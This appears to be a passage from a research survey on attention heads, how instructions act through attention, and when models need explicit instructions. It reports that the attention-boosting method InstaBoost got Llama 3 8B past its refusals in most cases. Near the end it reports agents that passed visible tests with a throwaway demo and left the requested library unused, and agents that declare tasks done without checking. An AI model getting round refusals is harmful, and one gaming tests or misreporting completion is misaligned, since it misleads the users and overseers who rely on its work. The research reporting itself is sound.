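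The share of the effect carried by the ten heads depends on instruction tuning as well as model size. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 106% in the base model but only 41% in the instruction-tuned version, and it also dropped in the other two matched pairs. Ten heads are also a smaller fraction of a larger model, falling from about 3% of the 336 heads in the smallest model to 0.2% of the 5,120 in the 72-billion-parameter one. The table therefore shows that a short list of heads accounts for less of the effect in the largest models, but not that each job uses a larger fraction of their heads.

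Armstrong also looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents the model's earlier answer. When he removed this direction across a range of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model, large or small. So for this behavior, a direction was a more reliable unit to interpret than a short list of heads.

### Features, groups and parts of heads

Features are an alternative unit to interpret. A polysemantic head can write the results of its different jobs in different directions, and heads that share a job still produce a combined output, so methods that look for output directions can in principle handle both cases. In Llama 3.1-8B, He and colleagues found small units that each narrow down a number in a sum. For "36+62=", one unit responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to first numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to first numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so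 only 36 meets all three conditions.

But restricting each feature to one output direction can split a single behavior across several features. In Pythia, He and colleagues found separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian, which may all be parts of the same general copying behavior. Multi-token transcoders have another limitation. They take the original heads' attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct those patterns from pairs of query and key features, but could not do so accurately with a small number of active pairs. Roughly a thousand features that performed induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, regardless of the total number of features.

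Researchers can also treat several heads as one unit, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with their 79 filter heads. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by the mixture of heads each feature used, the groups often had a recognisable theme, such as the current position in a sentence or induction in program code. Grouping helps when heads share a function, but each head may also have other functions.

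A third option is to divide the head. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular value decomposition to split each head's QK and OV circuits into separate directions, then trained a mask to keep only the directions needed for a task. In the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, a small subset of directions accounted for most of the heads' contribution to the task, though some were hard to interpret. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a duplicate-token head in the same circuit and finds parts that respond mainly to "John". Removing them greatly reduced the head's attention between the two mentions of that name. A head that seems to detect any repeated name may therefore use different parts for different names, although the method found no part specific to "Mary".

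*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the growing list of named heads because it does not show how heads relate to one another. The paper describes each head by the directions that its QK and OV circuits respond to most strongly. This places heads in a continuous space, where two heads can be partly alike without sharing a label.

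### Reasons to keep studying heads

A head is an actual part of the model, with its own attention pattern, and researchers can remove it or replace its output without first training another network. Most alternatives only approximate the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the parts their method classified as unnecessary, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after using 27% of its training compute. When an optimiser searched long enough for the most damaging combination of parts to weaken, the output collapsed.

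The alternatives also keep some of a head's structure. The 6,000 units in He and colleagues' work share only 96 QK circuits. Each circuit is about as large as an original head's because smaller ones performed much worse, which suggests that deciding where to attend often requires many dimensions at once. Luger and colleagues expect the right unit for attention to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different size or a modified softmax.

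*HydraHead* (2026) defends the head as a unit of interpretation by citing past results, including the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names. That circuit shows that heads can be useful units for describing how a model does a multi-step task, even if some heads contain smaller parts with distinct roles.

Luger and colleagues use heads as a stand-in for the right units because nobody yet knows what those units are in general. Heads they already understand can also be used to test new methods. A good method should split the line-width head into its three jobs and keep the answer-selection head whole if it has only one.

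## What does an instruction in the prompt change in the attention layers?

A model receives an instruction such as "name the fruit" as ordinary tokens, each with a key and a value. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can affect the answer only if later positions attend to it, directly or through positions in between. Attention adds information from the instruction to the residual stream at those later positions, and heads in later layers compute their queries from that stream.

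Suppose an early head at position $i$ gives an instruction token $m$ a weight of $\alpha_{im}$. The head then adds $\alpha_{im} W_O W_V x_m$ to the residual stream at $i$. If we set normalisation aside, this changes a later head's score for position $j$ by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{im}}{\sqrt{d}}\,(W_Q' W_O W_V x_m) \cdot k_j$$

where $W_Q'$ and $k_j$ belong to the later head.

In an invented example, a list contains "peach" and "hammer", whose keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). Without an instruction, the query at the end of the prompt is (1, 1, 0, 0), so both words have a score of 1 and get equal weights. If the instruction "name the fruit" adds (3, 0, 0, 0) to the query, the scores become 4 and 1, and the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. "Name the tool" might add (0, 3, 0, 0) instead, which would swap the two weights. The keys are the same in all three cases.

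### Text before the instruction and text after it

Because of the causal mask, an instruction placed after the text cannot change the text's keys and values. It can only change which of them later positions use, and the model must do any further work on what it retrieves at those positions. An instruction placed before the text can also change the keys and values themselves. The filter-head experiments found both cases.

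In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the request from the material it selects. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that turns an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. Each input was a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, followed by a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers ran the model on two inputs with different images and questions, then copied parts of one run into the other at the word that names the shape.

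When the queries of eight heads were copied from the other question, in 81.0% of cases the model gave the letter inside the shape that question had asked for. When eight heads instead used the other image's keys, in 83.1% of cases the model looked for the original shape in the place it occupied in that image. The question therefore affected the answer through the queries, while the keys, which the model had computed before the question, recorded where each shape was.

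*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compares placing the question before and after the image in vision-language models. The experiment blocked attention from the answer position to the question in every text layer. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. This drop is small partly because the question's content could still reach the answer through the tokens in between. When the question came before the image, the block had no effect, and the answer position relied on the image instead. We would expect this if the image tokens already contained what the model needed from the question.

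Putting the question first does not always help. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examines multiple-choice prompts in which the question and options come before the passage they are about. No option's vector can then contain evidence from the passage, so the model has to compare the two at the end. Accuracy drops, especially for the earlier options. The mask alone cannot explain that difference, because it blocks all the options from attending to the passage equally. The paper suggests that the drop is smaller for later options because they are nearer to the passage.

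### Sixteen heads that read an instruction

If several panels contain the requested shape, Qwen3-VL-8B lists their letters from left to right. Gandikota and colleagues added the sentence "List them from right to left." and the model reversed the order. To find the heads responsible, they blocked each of the 1,152 heads in turn from attending to this sentence, and also tested each as the only head that could attend to it. They chose a set of 16 heads in layers 18 to 23, then tested it on new images. In each test, the model had already written one letter:

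| Heads blocked from the instruction | Next letter follows left-to-right order |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| All 1,152 | 100.0% |
| The 16 selected heads | 98.4% |
| All except those 16 | 0.0% |
| 16 random heads from the same layers | At most 1.6% |

Blocking the same 16 heads from attending to seven other tokens of the question never restored the default order. This is strong evidence that these are the heads that fetch the instruction, at least for this sentence and this model.

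The instruction reverses the direction in which the model moves along the strip, but the model otherwise follows its usual procedure. After each letter, the model's vectors encode how far along the strip the list has got, and the model picks the nearest matching panel beyond that point. When the researchers made the last letter appear to come from a panel further along, the next answer also moved further in the requested direction in 66.0% of cases, compared with 73.8% without the instruction. The model was also less reliable with the requested order, passing all of the researchers' checks on 77.0% of the pairs of runs, compared with 87.9% for the default order.

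Later positions may fetch the result of a request instead of its words. In the single-letter task, the model had already worked out at the word "star" which panel to use. Sixteen other heads, which Gandikota and colleagues call relay heads, carried that result to the colon where the answer begins. When the researchers blocked the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its right answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the same test changed none of the answers, so the larger model has other ways to carry the result.

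The prompt's wording affects which tokens hold the result. With the standard question, replacing the relevant heads' outputs at the shape's name moved the answer to a different panel in 84% of cases. When two more sentences followed the name, the same replacement moved the answer in 52% of cases. That rose to 87% when the researchers also replaced the outputs at the tokens of those sentences.

### A summary at the end of the instruction

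*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) tested whether text-only models also condense an instruction into a few vectors, using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt began with an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym.", and ended with the item to process. The researchers saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark and inserted it at a filler token in a prompt that contained the item but no instruction.

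The correct answer moved up the model's ranking, most strongly when the vectors came from certain layers. The causal mask prevents these vectors from depending on the item, so the model had formed a usable summary of the task before processing the item. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the vectors instruction vectors. The experiment does not rule out that later positions also use the instruction's other words when those are available.

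Inserting vectors from two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. When the question was whether an animal can fly, for example, vectors from layers 3 and 7 of a 1-billion-parameter model worked well together but much less well alone. A researcher who patched one layer at a time could therefore underestimate the effect of both layers.

To see which heads use the vectors, the researchers followed the strongest attention at each step through the 1-billion-parameter models and kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. In most tasks, more of these paths started at the end of the instruction than at any other token. The exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." Most of its paths started at the first full stop, where the task was already clear.

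Different instructions involved similar heads in the early layers and different heads in the later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the instruction vector selects the circuit that handles the item. The evidence for this selection is weaker than the evidence for the vectors themselves. The tracing follows only the one or two positions that each head attends to most, so an attention sink can hide a smaller but useful weight. The similarity scores compare two versions of the tracing rather than two instructions. They also did not intervene on the paths.

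### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction to avoid a topic usually has to name or describe it, which adds keys and values for that topic to the prompt. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) studies the consequences in Llama 3.1 8B. The title refers to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." appeared either alone or followed by "Include white bear in the description." or "Do not mention white bear."

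Across 17 concepts, the forbidden words appeared in none of the responses to "do not mention" prompts. They appeared in 10.0% of responses when the prompt did not bring up the concept, and in 48.3% when it asked for the concept. Forbidding a concept therefore kept the words out more reliably than not bringing it up. However, responses to "do not mention" prompts were slightly closer in meaning to the concept, by 0.012 on the similarity measure, than responses to prompts that did not bring it up.

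On average, attention to the concept's tokens was 0.002 lower with a prompt that forbade the concept than with one that requested it. But some heads in the middle layers attended more to those tokens when the concept was forbidden. The largest increase was 0.068, in head 4 of layer 14. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model may have to keep representing a concept to avoid it.

That explanation is plausible, since copy-suppression heads lower a word's score by attending to it. But the researchers did not ablate any heads, so the extra attention might help the model avoid the word, make that harder, or do neither. Some heads may also be responding to the position of "white bear" rather than to the meaning of the prompt, since the phrase ends the sentence that forbids it but not the one that asks for it.

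### Raising attention to the instruction

Several methods increase attention to an instruction while the model runs, without further training. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compare two earlier ones with their own, InstaBoost. All three change attention scores before the softmax:

- PASTA adds $\log \alpha$, a negative number, to the scores of all tokens outside the instruction. It does this only in selected heads.
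- SpotLight acts in every head. If the instruction's share of attention $\psi$ is below a target, it adds $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens.
- InstaBoost adds the same number $B$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer.

We can use these formulas to work out what happens to heads that start with different shares of attention on the instruction. Here $\alpha$ is 0.01, SpotLight's target is 0.2, and $B$ is 1.61, which multiplies the exponential of each instruction token's score by 5:

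| Share before | PASTA, if it selects the head | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 17.4% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 40.0% | 76.9% |

SpotLight forces attention to the instruction even in heads that had almost none, including heads whose function may be unrelated to it. InstaBoost mainly strengthens existing attention to the instruction, so it leaves those heads nearly unchanged.

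Guardieiro and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B. The scores are the average share of responses that did what the researchers wanted:

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Express an emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Overcome refusals | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Answer questions | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
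| Avoid toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

Raising attention helped most with emotions and did not help with questions or toxicity. InstaBoost's largest gain came from getting models past their refusals, something developers usually want to prevent. That gain is also weak evidence about attention, because adding a random vector to the model's internal states scored 0.825 on the same tasks.

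Increasing attention to the instruction leaves less for the rest of the prompt. When the instruction was to sound sad and the user asked "How do you define art?", SpotLight with a target of 0.4 produced expressions of sadness and no definition. InstaBoost's answer stayed relevant even when the exponentials were multiplied by 19, though the text became less fluent. The comparison may have favored InstaBoost because Guardieiro and colleagues designed it, ran the comparison themselves, and tuned its strength for each task while keeping PASTA's settings fixed.

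They explain the trade-off with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply, boosting increases the influence that the other rules need to override the instruction by a factor of about

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine others and $e^B = 5$, this factor is 1.4. The boost also weakens any of the other nine rules that the answer needs. In a small network trained to apply such rules, a larger $B$ meant that an attacking text needed more repetition to succeed, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

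### When more attention does not change behavior

It is easy to check whether a robot follows an instruction, because its arm either goes to the named object or doesn't. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which predict future video together with a robot's movements. They measured the share of attention that image tokens gave to the words that distinguish one instruction from another, such as the name of the target. Across 48 combinations of model and instruction, this share correlated with success at −0.010. The 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.21, so the sample is too small to rule out a modest link.

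Training that made the models follow instructions better did not consistently raise this attention either. After long training on scenes where only the instruction determined the target, attention to the distinguishing words fell by about a fifth. Another training method, which rewarded the model for marking the requested object in its image tokens, raised it by about 17%. In both cases, this attention became more concentrated at the requested object, but a measure of that concentration did not predict success across the 48 combinations.

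Attention was also a poor guide to which layers mattered. In a model called Motus, Ji and colleagues swapped in a different instruction's contribution one layer at a time. Nearly all of the effect on the robot's movements came from layers 1 to 10, but attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28. Replacing only the instruction's keys in layers 1 to 10 switched the robot to the other behavior in 28 of 36 runs, while replacing only its values never did. So here the instruction worked mainly by changing attention weights, even though the total amount of attention didn't show which layers mattered. Out of 87 instruction pairs, these tests used six that clearly affected the robot's movements.

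A model can also retrieve an instruction but act on something else. In one model, Ji and colleagues isolated the part of the requested object's vectors that changed with the instruction and added 32 times that amount. The success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0% without further training. The instruction had therefore reached the right image tokens, but its effect was too weak to overcome a learned preference for another object.

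Robot policies that predict actions without video have similar problems. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that, after researchers moved an object, attention from its name to the object rose from 0% to 30% in the policy π0.5, but the arm still mostly went to where the object had been during training. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), corrections such as a change of direction got between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the policy. These corrections did not clearly work better than corrections with the opposite meaning in any policy.

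A new instruction sometimes fails to redirect attention. *DeRail* (2026) tests a robot policy by changing its instruction either at the start of a task or after 24 steps. The later change shifted attention in the main camera view 46.1% less than the earlier one, and much of the attention stayed on the gripper and the previous target.

InstaBoost's gains are compatible with these failures. The language model it modified had already learned to follow instructions, so extra attention to the instruction probably strengthened a signal that later layers used. If later layers give more weight to a habit than to the instruction, the extra attention may have little effect.

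### What instruction tuning changes

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of it. For each layer, they averaged attention over all heads and measured how much the average differed between models on ordinary sentences. They judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with the difference between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna.

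Instruction tuning changed attention by more than that gap in only one of four comparisons, the one for Vicuna with 13 billion parameters. Increasing the size from 7 to 13 billion parameters did so in all three model families. General attention to ordinary text therefore came mostly from pretraining.

The researchers then put an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before each sentence and measured how much attention changed within the sentence itself. It changed in every model. In LLaMA, the base model, the change shrank in the deeper layers, while in Alpaca and Vicuna it grew there. A prefix of five random words did not produce this growth. These models are old, and averaging over heads can hide large changes in a few heads, but later work is consistent with the pattern. For example, retrieval heads stay mostly the same when a base model gets further training.

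Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a similar division in OLMo-2. The base models already formed instruction vectors, and a simple classifier could identify the task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy, even when the instruction's wording varied. After instruction tuning, the useful vectors were spread over more layers and often came from later ones. They argue that pretraining creates the summary of the task and that instruction tuning teaches later layers to act on it. Vectors from the base models also improved the answer's rank, which directly supports the claim about pretraining. The claim about instruction tuning relies on the path tracing in the 1-billion-parameter models.

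## Do language models need to be told what to analyse?

The claim that users must tell a language model what to analyse combines three different claims:

- Without an instruction, a model does not pick out the relevant relations in a text.
- Without an instruction, it cannot know which of several possible analyses the user wants.
- Without an instruction, it does not apply checks that it is able to make.

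Learned attention is direct evidence about whether a model picks out relations. It cannot show what a user wants, because the prompt may not contain that information. To find out whether a model applies a check, researchers have to compare how it behaves with and without a request to check.

### One review and three requests

Suppose a shop receives this invented review: "The blender are great and I use it every day, but it arrived nine days late and the box was crushed." If an employee gives it to a model with no instruction, the model might summarise it, draft a reply or ask what to do with it. Any of these would be sensible. A request narrows the choice:

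| Request | Relations that matter | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sentiment? | "great" describes the blender, "late" and "crushed" describe the delivery | Positive about the blender, negative about the delivery |
| List any delivery complaints. | "late" goes with "arrived", "crushed" with "box" | It came nine days late in a crushed box |
| Correct the grammar. | "are" goes with the singular "blender" | "The blender is great…" |

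Training fixes the parameters, which determine what relations the model can detect. Before it processes this review, the model has already learned that "blender" is singular and that customers dislike late parcels. The prompt specifies which of these relations the answer should cover and what form the answer should take. A request that comes after the review does this by changing the queries at later positions.

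Even a clear request to classify sentiment can leave open what the sentiment is about. A shop rating its products would count this review as positive, while one rating its couriers would count it as negative. Neither the word "sentiment" nor the review indicates which label is right.

### Picking out what is relevant

Evidence from attention heads suggests that language models don't need an instruction to pick out relations. BERT developed heads that link objects to their verbs although its training included no grammatical labels, and some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku favour correct answers whatever the prompt.

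Behavioral tests support this. In The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, Terra Blevins describes experiments with GPT-NeoX, an early open 20-billion-parameter model. The prompt gave a few sentences with each word's part of speech, and the model then labeled a new sentence. For words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk" and "plants", it was right at least 80% of the time.

The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that each part of speech had the wrong name throughout the examples. Performance fell sharply, and the model often gave the original label anyway. Replacing the labels with numbers reduced performance much less. The examples therefore seem to have shown the model mainly which labels to use, not how to recognise a noun. However, the model's training text contained many labelled examples of the same task, so the model had not learned to recognise parts of speech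 from ordinary prose alone.

A harder test adds irrelevant material to the prompt. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that irrelevant sentences could substantially lower a model's results on primary-school maths problems. The strongest models are now less affected. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of them.

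The average combines gains on some questions with losses on others. On the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, GPT-5.5 lost 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a user could not predict them from the question alone.

Text that resembles the question lowers accuracy more than plain filler does. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, adding 20 distracting rules lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 26%, while adding 600 tokens of unimportant text lowered it only from 76.7% to 75.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than most other models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no errors with 128.

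Other tests found larger losses. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors caused average drops ranging from about 9% to nearly 80%, even in models that did well without them, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), open models did worse on later maths problems when one prompt contained several unrelated ones. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Frontier models did well on several simple tasks, but every model's performance fell steeply as the tasks became harder.

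The prompts in these tests stated the question but did not tell the model which sentences mattered. Strong models usually worked that out. When they failed, it was probably because the relevant sentences were hard to identify. A missing instruction was not the cause, since the models already had the question.

### Instructions without meaning, and models never trained on instructions

Two findings from 2024 complicate any simple account of what an instruction does. In the first, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, replaced instructions with random English words. Their prompts contained four worked examples, a description of the task, and a short question repeated after each example. These are the average scores on ten tasks for the smallest model and one of the two largest:

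| Prompt | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Examples and random-word instructions | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Examples and meaningful instructions | 40.7 | 64.5 |

GPT-2 XL's scores improved almost as much with random words as with real instructions, while Llama 2's improved only with real ones. The repeated text may have helped GPT-2 XL by marking where each answer belonged. Consistent with this, most models' scores fell by 20 to 35 points when the researchers left the short question out of the examples and kept it only at the end.

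Meaningless text now has much less effect on average than it once did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, made-up words barely changed the average scores of most current models. This was not a direct repeat of the earlier experiment, because the words came in one block before the question and did not mark out any examples.

Instruction tuning normally uses pairs of instructions and responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the responses alone, and the models still followed instructions. In comparisons scored by a judge model, they beat normally tuned models more than 40% of the time. Base models without either kind of tuning did so less than 10% of the time.

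Training on a single task often worked too, though less well. A model trained only on maths problems gave a fairly normal recipe when asked for tiramisu. The researchers also wrote three simple rules that adjusted a base model's word probabilities so that it ended answers sooner, avoided certain words and repeated fewer words. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won about 24% of comparisons.

These models still received instructions in the prompt, so the result does not show that prompts are unnecessary. It suggests that a base model already has most of what it needs to use an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues later found that base models form a usable summary of an instruction, as described in the last section, which fits this explanation.

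### Knowing what the user wants

Attention cannot retrieve information that is absent from both the prompt and the model's parameters. If a user leaves out such information, the model can only produce a guess or a clarifying question. This problem is common because people leave out a lot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time.

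Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people omit when they use deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and compared 203 first questions with the final versions. In 176 cases the final question added something new, most often the scope, such as a time or place (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

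They then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4. Removing even one key detail, such as the scope or a technical term, made the agents' reports significantly less useful for the original question. The agents had answered a somewhat different question, though their citations supported their claims about as well as with the full questions.

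Some loss was inevitable, because the researchers graded the reports against details that the agents never received. The agents' behaviour is more informative. They often failed to notice that details were missing, and when they did notice, they often continued without asking. Their searches also used fewer words from the user's question and more that came from neither the question nor the documents found so far, which suggests that they filled in the missing details with assumptions from training.

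Whether an agent asks for missing information also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and standing instructions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with most harnesses, but in 26.6% with one called NullClaw. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model. The benchmark's estimates suggest that getting answers would help agents finish tasks more than it would help them keep to the user's constraints.

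Guessing what a user wants can work when most users want the same thing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, they met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

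Correct guesses were also unstable. When developers updated a model, large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt did not include that requirement. These models are now old, and o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, guessed somewhat better than the others. But better guessing cannot establish whether the shop in our example wants to rate its blenders or its couriers.

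### Checking a request without being asked

A model may be able to find a mistake but not look for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested this with 1,200 maths problems that contained an error, such as two conflicting percentages. They gave each problem to the models with and without an instruction to check for errors, and counted how often the response pointed out the flaw:

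| Model | No instruction | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 left much of their ability unused. But some reasoning models found the error in their reasoning and left it out of the answer. In a quarter of the problems, the final question was not about the mistake, so a model might have found it and left it out as irrelevant. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) found a similar gap for requests to write code. DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models, pointed out 57% of the faulty premises unprompted.

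Newer models catch more problems without being asked, but the improvement is uneven. Arena, a site that compares models, reports results on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%. OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Longer reasoning did not reliably help and made several model families worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject such questions. That fits the large differences between companies, though the test does not isolate what changed in training.

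Flaws are harder to detect when they depend on details of the situation. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book in large print when the catalog has no information about print size. Without a prompt to check, GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 58.0%, while two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 detected only 19% and 23%. Models did worst when the request left out necessary information. When GPT-5.5 detected a problem, it usually identified the cause correctly, so detection was the main difficulty.

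A model that notices more false premises also does not always answer better. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of false premises in questions about the news but answered only 46% of those questions correctly. Grok 4 detected 59% and answered 70% correctly, often because its search found the right information anyway.

Reasoning models also check their own work without being asked. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22% to 35% of their self-corrections began with a suspicion but no explicit evidence of an error, which rarely happened in other models. Only about a quarter of these suspicions arose when the reasoning was wrong. Unprompted checking catches some hidden errors, but many of the checks are unnecessary.

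### Coding agents and their own work

The philosopher Dan Hicks makes a similar claim about coding agents in *LLMs lack latent attention?* (2026). Over three weeks of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he found Claude very good at spotting bugs and writing tests, but "only when explicitly instructed to do so". He writes that by default it would declare a task complete without any validation, even when its own plan ended with a list of checks.

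Hicks explains this with an idea from the cognitive scientist Jelle Bruineberg. People have many goals that do not matter at a given moment, and "latent attention" monitors them so that they can become active when circumstances change. Hicks suggests that Claude lacks such a mechanism. "Attention" here has a different meaning than it does in "attention layer". A map of attention weights could not show whether an agent keeps track of an unstated goal, so the claim needs behavioural evidence.

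Hicks reports his own experience without measurements, and measured behavior varies widely between models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, while Gemini Flash never did. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), six models fixed bugs using the same harness. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%.

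It is also hard to know when an agent is working unprompted. The harness in that experiment already recommended testing unusual cases. According to *PhysCodeGym* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent has a standing instruction to "proactively run tests" when it works without asking for approval. The researchers saw no equally broad instruction in the versions of Claude Code they examined. Those versions are newer than the one Hicks used, but the comparison shows that two agents may behave differently because of text the user never sees.

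Some agents check their work too much. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its own tests first passed. With one harness, these extra commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in at least 80% of the runs the agent submitted the code it already had.

Chen, Peng and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file per task, and it began doing so in an additional 93.2% of tasks. It solved 359 of 500 tasks both with and without the instruction. With the instruction, it fixed 27 bugs it had previously missed, failed on 27 it had previously fixed, and produced 20% more output. Two other models that were told not to write tests solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, differences small enough to be chance. These results suggest that failing to test was not the main problem, but the study counted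 only new test files, so GPT-5.2 may already have been checking its work in other ways.

An agent's own tests can also share its mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a program in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, it also passed the hidden tests for the new features only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time.

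Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same problem in ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of sequences of 20 requests in which each built on the last. They usually stopped when their own tests passed, so the next request built on any mistake those tests had missed. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with such mistakes than when they started the same requests from the human developers' code.

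Cuadron and Gupta also asked the models to judge finished code, half of it wrong. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The agent that wrote the wrong code had already missed its errors, so these errors were probably harder to find than average. Even so, the result contradicts the assumption that agents could catch such errors if asked, because the models mostly lacked the ability to find them.

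### When an instruction helps

An explicit instruction helps most when it tells the model something it could not infer. In Yang and colleagues' study of unstated requirements, models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that applied under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather. A user therefore gains more by stating unusual conditions than by asking for a clear summary. The same was true of feedback in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, where telling agents which test had failed worked about as well as telling them three times that something was wrong.

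An instruction can also get a model to make a check that it is able to make but tends to skip. On flawed maths problems, this kind of instruction helped models from early 2025 a lot. It should help less when a model already makes the check, and the only way to find out how much it helps is to try the same task with and without the instruction.

Stating what a model already does by default adds little. In the study of unstated requirements, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' real prompts even when the prompt left them out. A long list of requirements can do harm, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Asking for tests can also distort the work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could see the tests passed them by building the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, and left the software library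 the user had requested unused or missing.

For the blender review, telling a model that "great" describes the blender probably wouldn't change its answer, but telling it to rate only the product would.
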